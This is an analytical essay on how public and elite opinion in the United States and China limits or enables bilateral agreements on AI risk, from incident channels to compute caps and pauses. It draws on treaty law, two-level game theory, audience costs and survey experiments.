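# Domestic public opinion as a constraint on US-China agreements about AI risk

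## What kind of agreement is at stake, and who has to approve it

The United States and China build the most advanced artificial intelligence systems, and both governments have acknowledged that these systems pose risks that cross borders. A model might help someone design a new pathogen, escape its operators' control, or raise a false alarm during a military crisis. Since 2023 they have talked, on and off, about reducing these risks together. Any agreement has to hold up at home as well as abroad. As with nuclear weapons and climate change, this raises the question of how far the public and influential people in each country limit what their leaders can sign, and how far they push their leaders towards an agreement.

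In American polls, large majorities want AI development slowed or put under firmer control. The US and Chinese governments have agreed only to talks, statements of principle and, at a summit in September 2026, a channel for AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. This gap could mean that the US government is ignoring its voters, but there are other possible explanations. Voters who want AI controlled may want Washington to do it alone, and may dislike any bargain with Beijing. Support for control may be widespread but too weak for any politician to fear ignoring it. People with more influence than ordinary voters may object. Public opinion may also matter little, since two rivals that cannot check each other's data centers would struggle to agree even if both publics strongly wanted them to. Which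 explanation is right depends partly on the kind of agreement, because a telephone line and a halt to research need the approval of very different people.

### Five possible agreements and who would pay for them

An incident channel is the least demanding kind of agreement. Officials on one side use it to tell the other about an AI accident or attack, so that nobody mistakes it for a hostile act. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, worked on such a channel with Chinese officials before the September summit, and that the American side proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The White House has not defined an "incident", so the burden on companies and officials is unclear. A company might see its own failure reported to a foreign government, and security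 officials would have to reveal some of what they know. Neither burden seems large enough to mobilize many opponents. Even so, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, responded to the deal by warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Another kind of agreement is a promise to keep humans in control of weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrow one about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Any such promise would restrict the armed forces, and how much depends on which weapons it covers. Generals have little reason to want AI making nuclear launch decisions, so they would give up little in a promise limited to those. Extending it to drones or missile defense would cut into programs that officers and arms manufacturers are counting on.

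Shared testing standards would directly affect AI companies. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposes a loose version in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two compare methods, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. If these tests became compulsory, American developers would probably be affected more than Chinese ones, because Chinese regulators already require companies to register and test models. Security officials worry that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan therefore suggests sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. That is sensible policy, but an American politician would still have to defend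 helping China make its models slightly more capable.

There is some evidence that the two sides could find common ground for such standards. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need for users to know how a system works. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. Governments that publish similar documents at home may also be unwilling to sign an agreement with each other.

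Verified limits on training or computing power would be a much bigger step. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and for the largest models it takes huge numbers of specialized chips. A limit might cap the computation used to train one model, or the chips that one company or country may use. Verifying it would take inspections or monitoring inside data centers. In both countries, the burden would fall on AI developers, chip makers and their investors, and on security agencies that do not want foreigners near sensitive sites. China's leaders would also face an awkward choice of terms. Beijing would see a cap that preserved the present gap in computing power as a permanent version of the American export controls that keep advanced chips out of China, but Washington would see an equal cap as giving away a lead.

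Loosening those export controls on chips in exchange for AI safety commitments would give everyone in Washington who supports the controls a reason to fight the safety provisions. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if that exchange is all Chinese officials want, arguing that safety work done as a half-hearted concession will not succeed. The exchange is tempting while the controls are in dispute, as they still were after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A May 2026 analysis from Fudan University cited reports that trade negotiators now handle most AI issues on both sides, and predicted that the dialogue would lean towards export controls as a result.

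A joint pause, in which both countries stop training more capable models for a time, would impose all of these burdens. It would also hurt businesses that have planned around the next generation of models and any leader who had promised to win the AI race. Yet of the five kinds of agreement, a pause is the closest to what those majorities tell pollsters they want. The agreement with the broadest public support may therefore be the one that would face the best-organized resistance. In July 2026, Sheehan judged that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably out of reach for now.

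### American approval

An American president can make a promise to another government in four ways, which differ mainly in who else has to agree. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) explains them for members of Congress. A treaty, in American usage, is a binding agreement that two-thirds of the senators present must approve. If all 100 vote, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. The Senate can also attach conditions. A "reservation" changes US obligations, and the other country has to accept it; an "understanding" states how the United States interprets a clause. A president who rejects the Senate's conditions cannot ratify the treaty.

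An executive agreement also binds the country but doesn't need the two-thirds vote. Congress approves a congressional-executive agreement through ordinary legislation, which takes a majority in each house, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. A sole executive agreement relies only on the president's own powers. The courts have never clearly defined the limits of those powers, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has cited them as the only legal basis for several recent agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine.

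The fourth form is the political commitment, a promise that is not legally binding and is easy to make because it needs no vote. The United States and China appear to have used only this form for AI so far. Breaking a public promise can still embarrass a government and lead the other side to break its own. The State Department cited the president's constitutional authority to conduct diplomacy as a legal basis for every non-binding instrument for which it had published one by July 2026, including a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI.

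A political commitment is easier to make, but it doesn't give the president any new legal powers. A president can promise to staff a hotline, but capping the training of AI models requires legal authority over the companies that train them. If no existing statute supplies that authority, Congress has to. Many treaties also take effect in American courts only after Congress passes a further law. Verified limits or a pause would therefore probably have to go through Congress, whatever the two leaders called the document, while a hotline would not.

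The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every binding agreement that had bypassed the Senate. In 2022 Congress extended this requirement to important non-binding instruments. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in a report printed in the Congressional Record (2022), defended the change as a matter of accountability to Congress and openness to the public. The State Department must now report every month. It must include a non-binding instrument if the instrument could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority-party member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used that provision to request the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United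 States, and the Secretary of State later supplied it.

An AI deal with China would seem to meet the test easily, but the reporting duty has gaps. It does not cover non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so a promise about weapons, or an incident channel run by the military, might never reach the committees by this route. The Act also does not clearly require non-binding oral promises to be written down, and leaders at a summit may well make a promise that way. Compliance is also uneven. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, urged the State Department to report more promptly and completely, and in August a federal judge allowed most of a lawsuit over late and missing publications to go ahead.

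Reporting an agreement to Congress gives its opponents information but no veto. Congress has sometimes gone further with what the Congressional Research Service (2023) calls "report-and-wait" laws. Some of these let an agreement take effect after a fixed period unless Congress passes a resolution against it, while others require Congress to approve it first. Such laws are common for trade, and Congress has also applied them to non-binding instruments, so a Congress suspicious of an AI deal would have a model to copy.

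Leaving an international agreement is far easier than joining one. A president can leave a sole executive agreement without consulting anyone. Barack Obama, for example, joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Senate approval does not offer much more protection. In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. In *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, Nevitt and Patel (2026) expect the exit to stand. When Jimmy Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed a senator's challenge without deciding who holds the power to withdraw, and a challenge to George W. Bush's exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty failed in a lower court. According to Just Security, the mainstream legal view is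 that a president may leave a Senate-approved treaty if the exit is lawful under international law.

Some lawyers dispute that a president can withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues for a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving a treaty would take the same kind of approval as joining it, but no court has squarely adopted this rule. Congress could try to limit withdrawal by statute. In 2019 it required advance notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which covers surveillance flights, but the Justice Department said the requirement interfered with the president's exclusive authority. A Chinese negotiator therefore has good reason to count on any American commitment only until the next change of president.

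### Chinese approval

China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1990), sets the formal procedure. The State Council, the central government under the premier, concludes treaties and agreements. The most important ones then go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the national legislature between its yearly sessions. These include political treaties, agreements that conflict with Chinese law, and any agreement whose parties have decided that it needs ratification. The president ratifies them in accordance with the Standing Committee's decision. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval, and a ministry can conclude one within its own field if the matter is not of major importance. A technical arrangement on testing might qualify, but a cap on computing power would not.

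The Communist Party's leadership makes the real decision, and recent rules make this fairly explicit. Regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report treaties that touch vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (Xinhua, 2023) places all foreign relations under the Party's "centralized and overall leadership" and leaves strategy to a central leading body for foreign affairs. Nobody expects the Standing Committee to reject a treaty that reaches it, so China has no equivalent of the 34 senators who can block a treaty in the United States.

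China's 1990 law has a rule similar to Koh's, under which withdrawing from a treaty follows the same procedure as concluding it. The rule constrains withdrawal less than it seems to, since the same leadership controls both steps. But China does not have the regular changes of governing party that have led the United States to join and leave the Paris agreement. The 2023 law treats the public mainly as people to be won over, in an article directing the state to promote "public understanding of and support for" its foreign policy. This may suggest that public opinion does not bind the leadership, but it may also suggest that the leadership thinks public support is worth having.

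### Where opinion can act

Scholars of negotiation use "ratification" more broadly than lawyers do. They mean any domestic approval an agreement needs, whether a formal vote or the consent of people who could wreck it. In that sense, even a hotline needs ratification from the agencies that would have to staff it, and every agreement China makes needs ratification too.

Public opinion can block a treaty outright, as when 34 senators vote no because their voters or donors would punish a yes. It can also change the terms, usually before any vote and out of public view. A president who expects to lose in the Senate may choose a political commitment instead, or drop the inspections that would have caused the fight. Chinese leaders may refuse wording that makes them look as if they gave in to American pressure. No AI treaty has ever failed in the Senate, but that is weak evidence about how much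 opinion matters, because negotiators do not normally submit agreements they expect to be rejected. The terms they left out are better evidence of its influence.

Public opinion can also determine whether a deal survives after it is approved. The drawbacks of a cap on computing power would appear later, when a company had to cancel a project or a rumor of Chinese cheating reached Congress. The danger on the American side is a new president who campaigned against the deal, while on the Chinese side it is more likely a shift within the leadership, or a crisis in which keeping a promise to Washington looks humiliating.

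"Opinion" here means the views of two groups, which may want different things. The mass public is everyone who might answer a poll, vote or protest. Elites are people with direct influence on policy, such as legislators, officials, company leaders and prominent scientists. A few dozen officials can set up an incident channel without the public noticing, or let one lapse. A pause would be hard to hide and would need at least the public's tolerance, but it would also have to overcome opposition from executives and legislators who stand to lose by it. In the United States, the public influences such people mostly through elections, or through their fear of the next one. Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, so their views matter to the extent that leaders worry about unrest or their own standing.

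Politicians and experts also shape public opinion. Few people in either country have a settled view on how to verify a limit on computing power, and many will form one by listening to the ones they already trust.

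## The theory: how domestic audiences limit and strengthen negotiators

A president who wants an AI agreement with China has to bargain with Chinese officials and also with the senators, agencies, companies and voters whose approval the agreement needs. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this a two-level game, in which each leader sits at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with party figures, agency heads and interest groups. A move that makes sense at the foreign table, such as giving up territory or letting energy prices rise, may be ruinous at the domestic one, and the leader has to act consistently at both.

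In Putnam's model, negotiators reach a tentative deal, and then people in each country decide whether to ratify it. In practice these steps overlap, because negotiators consult people at home beforehand and drop ideas they expect to be rejected. But both countries have to ratify the same text, so a legislature that amends the deal has in effect rejected it, unless the other side accepts the change. The choice at home is therefore between the deal on offer and no deal. A senator who thinks an AI agreement is weak may still vote for it if having no agreement looks worse.

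A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that would win the necessary approval there. Two governments can agree only on terms that lie inside both win-sets, so a deal becomes more likely as either win-set grows. During the long talks over the Falkland Islands before the 1982 war, Britain or Argentina rejected several tentative deals for domestic reasons. Putnam thinks war became almost inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

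Small win-sets also make promises less reliable. Game theorists usually worry about voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from cheating. Putnam added involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep a promise but cannot get it approved at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress never approved the change. Twenty years later, German officials hesitated to coordinate economic policy with Ronald Reagan because they doubted that he could deliver a cut in the budget deficit, even if his promise was sincere. Inspections may deter a government from cheating, but they do not help a president win the votes to approve an agreement. The other side can also find it hard to tell the two kinds of defection apart, since a leader who has decided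 to cheat has reason to blame the legislature.

### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

People who lose little when talks fail are hard to satisfy. Putnam expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have small win-sets for this reason, and so to sign fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. With AI, how much people think they would lose depends heavily on what they believe about the technology. An American who thinks an uncontrolled race could end in catastrophe sees a lot to lose if the talks collapse, while one who expects the United States to win the race safely sees very little and may prefer no deal to almost any deal.

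It also matters who takes part. Companies with a lot at stake will lobby, while most citizens ignore the issue. Publicity can draw more people in, but this often makes agreement harder because the newcomers tend to be less worried about the talks failing. Putnam thinks publicity reduced both sides' flexibility in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson toured the country hoping that a larger audience would help get the Treaty of Versailles through the Senate, but the Senate rejected it. Publicity could help or hurt an AI agreement, depending on whether the people it draws in are more afraid of AI or of China.

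Disagreement at home sometimes widens the range of agreements a country can ratify. In Putnam's example, a country is considering two versions of an agreement, A and B. If 90 percent of people would accept only A and 10 percent would accept either, only A can pass. But if 45 percent would accept only A, 45 percent only B and 10 percent either, both versions can win with 55 percent. A cap on computing power might divide Americans in this way, since some would find it too strict and others too loose. Few Americans, however, would complain that China had conceded too much. When hawks and doves disagree only about how hard to push, division just makes ratification riskier.

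Putnam's main example of useful division is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. In each government, a faction already wanted the policy but was outnumbered until foreign pressure helped it prevail. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, acted reluctant in public but privately welcomed the pressure. An AI agreement might work the same way if officials in Washington or Beijing who already want stricter testing could use the other government's demands to win the argument at home.

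A two-thirds requirement for approval also shrinks the win-set, while strong party discipline enlarges it. Leaders who are free from domestic pressure have larger win-sets but a weaker bargaining position abroad, because diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily claim that their public would reject a bad deal.

Leaders can also try to enlarge the win-set. The Carter White House offered public works projects and other favors to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal treaty ratified. Putnam points out that the value of such a side payment depends on the votes it changes, not on what it is worth to the country as a whole. A Chinese promise to buy more soybeans would help an AI treaty only if it won over a senator whose vote was in doubt.

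A negotiator may even appeal to people in the other country. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund's negotiator in Italy consulted the unions and left-wing leaders who opposed the Fund's demands for austerity, then reworked the program around long-term investment. The Communists supported the new version at first, but their support later collapsed. Such appeals are more likely to backfire when the audience sees the foreigner as an adversary. If Chinese officials urged American voters to support an AI treaty, they would probably hurt its chances.

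Finally, the leader can refuse a deal that would pass. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations. Britain and France were also willing to accept those reservations, but Wilson was not. Even if a majority supports controlling AI, there may therefore be no agreement if the president does not want one or would have to offend loyal supporters to get it.

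### An invented example: inspecting data centers

A hypothetical example shows how much the legal form of an agreement can matter. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's large data centers. The Americans want more inspections because they fear cheating, and the Chinese want fewer because they fear spying. The president would accept 4 or more. Majorities in the Senate and the House demand at least 8. The senator who would supply the 67th vote for a treaty demands at least 14. Beijing will accept at most 10.

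| Form of agreement | Fewest inspections the American side will approve | Possible deals if Beijing accepts up to 10 | Possible deals if Beijing accepts up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment or sole executive agreement | 4 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 6 |
| Agreement approved by a majority in Congress | 8 | 8 to 10 | None |
| Treaty | 14 | None | None |

If Beijing accepts at most 10 inspections, a treaty is impossible, even though the president, most of the Senate and the Chinese government could all accept 8, 9 or 10. An ordinary law could approve those numbers if a simple majority were enough, but ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, so the sixtieth senator may matter more than the fifty-first. A deal at 9 or 10 could still pass if that senator requires at least 9 inspections, but no deal acceptable to Beijing could pass if the senator requires 12.

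If Beijing's ceiling falls to 6 inspections, the only possible deal is a promise that the president makes alone, on terms that most senators consider too weak. The president can promise 5 inspections, but letting foreign inspectors into privately owned data centers may take a new law. A Congress that wants at least 8 inspections may refuse to pass it. The president would then have to break the promise, which is involuntary defection even though the agreement itself never needed a vote. If Beijing's ceiling is 10, a careful president could avoid the problem by settling on at least 8 from the start.

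The example assumes that every American wants more inspections. But Chinese inspectors would visit American sites too, so some legislators and companies would want a maximum number of inspections as well as a minimum. The American win-set would then shrink from both ends.

### When tied hands help

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a negotiator's power often comes from being visibly unable to make concessions. In the example, a president who can sign alone can bargain over a range of 4 to 10 inspections a year, and if the two sides split the difference, they settle on 7. If the president needs a majority in Congress, the range narrows to 8 to 10 and the midpoint is 9, so the need for approval gains the United States two more inspections a year. Carter's negotiators used this tactic on Panama, warning its government several times that any canal treaty would have to satisfy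 at least 67 senators.

The advantage disappears if the constraint is too tight. If the president needs the senator who demands 14 inspections, there is no deal. If Beijing's ceiling is 6, needing a majority in Congress prevents a likely settlement of 5. Schelling also warned that an immovable position may go beyond what the other side can concede. In this example, a domestic constraint improves the president's terms only if it requires more than 4 inspections, the president's own minimum, and no more than Beijing's ceiling.

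Negotiators also have to guess where these limits are. The president has reason to exaggerate the Senate's demands, so Beijing has reason to doubt what he says about them. If he insists that nothing below 10 can pass while Beijing's real ceiling is 9, the talks may fail even though both countries would have ratified 8 or 9. Putnam says a negotiator should ideally convince the other side that the present offer will certainly pass but that one slightly more generous to them would probably fail. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see Schmidt to help show that freeing oil prices immediately was politically impossible but that freeing them by 1981 was possible.

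A hostile Senate makes American demands more believable, but doubt about ratification also makes American promises less believable, which can cancel the gain. If Beijing thinks there is an even chance that Congress will reject a deal at 9 inspections, it risks having to defend an unpopular concession at home and getting nothing for it, so it will want something extra in return.

Chinese negotiators also know that an American president can make a political commitment without the Senate, so they can suggest one when an American official says the Senate would never agree. That reply works well for an incident channel, but less well for inspections or limits on computing power, which would probably have to go through Congress anyway. Schelling's advantage should therefore be greatest for the kinds of AI agreement that are hardest to conclude.

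The tactic also depends on the other side understanding American politics. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about domestic politics in the other countries, even though their governments were friendly and dealt with each other constantly. A Chinese leader who thought the White House had staged the opposition in Congress would see no reason to make concessions because of it.

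### Audience costs and softness costs

Putnam's account deals mainly with whether leaders can get an agreement approved, while the theory of audience costs helps explain whether they keep their word afterwards. An audience cost is the domestic support a leader loses by going back on a public threat or promise.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a military crisis in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a domestic political penalty, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. Bluffing therefore becomes more dangerous over time, and a leader unwilling to fight has good reason to back down early. A leader who continues shows that the threat is probably serious. The audience cost may eventually grow so large that the leader would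 rather fight than retreat. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is less likely to back down, and that democracies can signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

*Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev 2012) lists the strong assumptions behind the model. Backing down must hurt a leader more than simply losing whatever was in dispute, and this extra penalty must grow as the crisis escalates, until war looks better than retreat. The leader must have no other way to coerce the opponent, and making the threat must not make it harder for the opponent to concede. Fearon assumed, rather than derived, that audiences punish leaders for backing down, and Slantchev says later theorists have struggled to explain why self-interested audiences and leaders would behave this way.

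Fearon wrote about threats, but his reasoning also applies to promises, such as an AI agreement. Suppose a president has publicly promised to allow inspections and could later gain by refusing them, for example by keeping a project secret. The president keeps the promise if the audience cost of breaking it is greater than the gain. If Chinese officials can see that the audience cost is greater, the American public's likely reaction gives them more reason to trust the president's promise.

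The same public can stop the president from making the promise. Many voters may dislike any deal with a rival, even a good one. A leader who makes such a deal loses some domestic support, and so signs only if the gain from the deal is greater than that loss. In the inspection example, a president who would privately accept 4 inspections might refuse anything below 7 if signing would lose a lot of support.

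Both costs grow with public attention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a deal is worth 6 points of political support to the president and that breaking it later would be worth 3. Let *t* be public attention, *p* how strongly people react to a broken promise, and *h* how strongly they react to a deal with China. The audience cost of breaking the deal is *pt*, and the softness cost of signing it is *ht*. The president signs the deal if *ht* < 6 and keeps it if *pt* > 3.

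If *p* and *h* are both 1, attention has to lie between 3 and 6. At an attention level of 2, the president would sign and then break the promise, and Beijing, foreseeing this, has little reason to sign. At 4, the president signs and keeps the promise. At 8, the president won't sign, even though the promise would be kept. If hostility to a deal doubles, so that *h* is 2, attention would have to be both above 3 and below 3, so no agreement is possible. More generally, some level of attention works only if *g*/*p* is smaller than *b*/*h*, where *g* is the gain from breaking the deal and *b* is the gain from making it. Making AI a bigger political issue could therefore make an agreement possible or prevent one, depending on how much attention AI already gets and how voters feel about China.

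In the formula, anger at broken promises is separate from hostility to China, but the two may be linked. Voters who hated the deal may be pleased when the president abandons it, in which case audience costs would protect only popular agreements. A successor may also not face these costs, having never made the promise.

Making a concession secretly keeps a leader from looking soft to voters, but it also means those voters can't punish the leader for breaking the promise. In the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He kept the second promise secret mainly so that allies would not see the United States as an unreliable protector. An AI deal made the same way might be easier to sign, but Chinese officials could not count on American voters to enforce it.

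### Audiences in autocracies

Autocrats can have a domestic audience even if they don't face voters. Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that most authoritarian leaders depend on other powerful people who can remove them. These people can make a leader's threats or promises credible only if they are able to act together and have reason to do so. They must think that backing down after a threat is worse than never having made it. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the leader could lose office.

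These elites have difficulty coordinating. An official who acts alone against the leader may go to prison, while one who joins a successful group may keep his job or get a better one. Each therefore waits until he knows what the others will do, and a leader who controls the secret police can make it dangerous to ask. A leader who controls appointments can also fill high offices with people who would fall with him. Nikita Khrushchev did not fully control either the secret police or appointments. The plotters who removed him from the Soviet leadership in 1964 first secured the KGB's cooperation, and nearly all top officials kept their positions afterwards. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 Politburo members, and foreigners had no reason to think that anyone could punish him.

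Weeks therefore separates one-party states such as the later Soviet Union from personalist regimes, in which one man controls the security services and the top jobs. In a statistical analysis of military disputes, she found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in showing that their threats were serious. The exceptions were personalist regimes, monarchies in which the king rules without his extended family, and states whose political rules had recently changed.

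By Weeks's reasoning, Xi Jinping can face audience costs even though China is a one-party state, provided that senior Party figures can safely discuss his failures and replace him without losing their own positions. The more he personally controls security and promotions, the closer China comes to the personalist type, and the less credibility his promises gain from the threat of punishment. China's removal of the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018 suggests movement in that direction, but it does not show what the Party's leaders could do after a serious failure. Nationalist protests by ordinary citizens may add some pressure, if the government allows them.

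Even a strong elite audience might not help an AI agreement. Weeks wrote mainly about threats against foreign rivals. Party elites who would punish Xi for retreating in a military crisis might also punish him for letting American inspectors into Chinese data centers, and might be content if he later expelled them.

### Do audience costs appear in real crises?

Historians and political scientists have struggled to find leaders whose publics punished them simply for breaking their word. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for cases that should have favored the theory, especially ones with clear ultimatums and an active public, and found hardly any such punishment. Leaders usually keep their threats vague so they can back down later. Voters care more about whether the policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said. People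 may also worry about their country's honor whether or not the leader has made a threat. The authoritarian governments being threatened rarely seem to consider audience costs.

The Suez crisis of 1956 is their clearest case. Britain and France gave Egypt an ultimatum over the canal, attacked when Egypt refused, and withdrew within days under American pressure. Fearon's reasoning implies that voters would punish both governments for failing to follow through. But in September, before the ultimatum, 49 percent of British respondents disapproved of threatening to send in troops and 34 percent approved. In December, 53 percent said accepting the ceasefire had been right. The prime minister, Anthony Eden, resigned because of illness, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. Satisfaction with the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29 percent before the crisis to 39 percent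 the following March.

Snyder and Borghard think Carter lost support during the Iran hostage crisis because his policy looked weak. By January 1980, months before he threatened military force to free the hostages, 58 percent of Americans already said he should have taken stronger action. Kennedy also worried about looking weak over Cuba, and he and his brother Robert agreed in private that he would have been impeached if he had not acted. But most Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba before he made any commitment, so it is hard to say how much his words added to the pressure.

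The war between India and China in 1962 bears more directly on how Beijing reads foreign opinion. Jawaharlal Nehru published India's uncompromising letters to China in 1959, and the Indian press and parliament became hostile to any compromise over the border. Some scholars think Mao Zedong did not understand India's pluralist politics and took criticism in the Indian media as evidence of what the Indian government wanted. Public opinion that constrains a leader gives no bargaining advantage if the other side cannot distinguish it from the government's own views. Other explanations are possible, including that Chinese leaders expected India to fight and were not afraid of losing.

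The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012. He studied crises between great powers that involved at least one democracy and ended without war, according to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*. In Slantchev's summary, Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders avoid statements that would tie their hands, that opponents ignore such statements when leaders do make them, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

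Slantchev agrees that other factors mattered more in many crises, but he finds the rest of Trachtenberg's argument inconsistent. If leaders avoid public commitments because breaking them would hurt them politically, then audience costs exist, and opponents would have to be remarkably unperceptive to ignore them. He also draws on Trachtenberg's cases. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and his government suffered serious political damage at home when it accepted what looked like a humiliating defeat. Slantchev is only partly right about the inconsistency. A leader may know exactly how angry voters would be, while a foreign government misses this because it sees its rival as a single actor. Snyder and Borghard cite psychological research suggesting that this mistake is common.

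Audience costs are also hard to detect when they work. If leaders fear punishment, they will seldom make empty threats, so historians will seldom see anyone punished. Snyder and Borghard reply that some leaders do back down, as Eden did, and that the consequences can be observed. In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu (2012) share some of the doubts about the theory but argue that tracing decisions through individual crises is a much weaker test than the critics believe.

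The statistical evidence also has problems. Snyder and Borghard cite a review which found that several prominent studies relied on databases in which many cases contained no relevant threat. Weeks used a general record of military disputes, so her results may have the same weakness. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates audience costs for each country separately instead of using democracy as a stand-in for them. It finds that a free press, the rules for removing a leader and a history of rivalry all affect these costs. This approach suits the United States and China better than labeling one a democracy and the other an autocracy, but the study still concerns disputes that might lead to war.

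None of this settles what happens when a leader breaks a promise to cooperate. Snyder and Borghard studied only threats and took no position on whether promises work the same way. Researchers can use survey experiments to ask people directly how they would react, but reading about an invented president is not the same as living through a crisis. The historical cases make it doubtful that voters would punish a president for abandoning an AI agreement they had never liked.

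### What the theories predict for an AI agreement

These ideas lead to predictions that evidence from surveys, past negotiations and the AI talks can support or undermine:

- **Weak legal forms.** If Putnam is right, the two governments should choose forms that need fewer approvals when they expect opposition, and should drop inspections or limits on companies before they drop a whole agreement. A binding agreement with intrusive inspections that passed the Senate over strong, organized opposition would count against this.

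- **Better terms from a skeptical Senate.** Schelling's conjecture implies that American negotiators get more when they can point to a real need for approval, as long as the other side can still accept what the Senate wants. Records of the talks should then show foreign negotiators conceding in order to help an agreement through the Senate. If they ignored the Senate or did not believe the warnings, the conjecture fails.

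- **Punishment for breaking a promise.** Under the theory of audience costs, people should judge a president who promises limits on AI and then abandons them more harshly than one who never promised any. This should hold even among people who disliked the limits. Snyder and Borghard's findings suggest that only those who wanted the limits would object.

- **A penalty for dealing with China.** If softness costs are large, support for a limit on AI should fall when people learn that it is part of a deal with Beijing, even if the limit itself stays the same. If support holds steady or rises, the public is less of an obstacle than politicians may fear.

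- **The effect of attention.** Rising public interest in AI should help an agreement when most of the newly attentive people fear AI more than they distrust China, and hurt it when the reverse is true. Polls that measure only agreement, and not how much people care, cannot distinguish these cases.

- **Elite punishment in China.** If Weeks is right, Chinese promises should be more credible when senior figures outside Xi's personal control have a stake in them and could punish him for breaking them. Signs that he can dismiss such people freely would mean that Washington has to rely more on inspections and on Beijing's own interest in the agreement.

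- **Obstacles unrelated to opinion.** If the real difficulty is that neither government can check the other's data centers, talks on strict limits should stall even when both publics and most elites would accept them. Better methods of verification should then do more for an agreement than any change in the polls.

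## Survey experiments: what makes people accept or punish a deal with a rival

Deals with rivals, like broken threats, are hard to study in the historical record because leaders avoid moves they expect voters to punish. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) cites evidence that doves, leaders who favor compromise over confrontation, may wait until they are comfortably ahead in the polls before approaching a rival. If such a leader stays popular after signing a deal, voters may have liked the deal, or they may have liked the leader so much that the deal made no difference.

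In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a story and randomly assign each person to read one. If the groups are large, random assignment spreads Democrats, Republicans and people who fear China fairly evenly across them, so a sizable difference in the answers almost certainly comes from the story. Suppose 50 percent of one group approve of a president who turns down an AI deal with Beijing, while 42 percent of another group approve of a president who signs it. Signing lowered approval by 8 percentage points, which is the softness cost in that story. Researchers can measure an audience cost in the same way, by varying whether the president keeps a promise.

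### Broken threats and broken promises

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments in public opinion surveys. People thought worse of a president who threatened another country and then backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions and grew as the president escalated. It was especially clear among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy. Tomz also found preliminary evidence that people cared about the international reputation of the country or its leader, which partly answers Slantchev's complaint that theorists had struggled to explain why audiences would punish a retreat.

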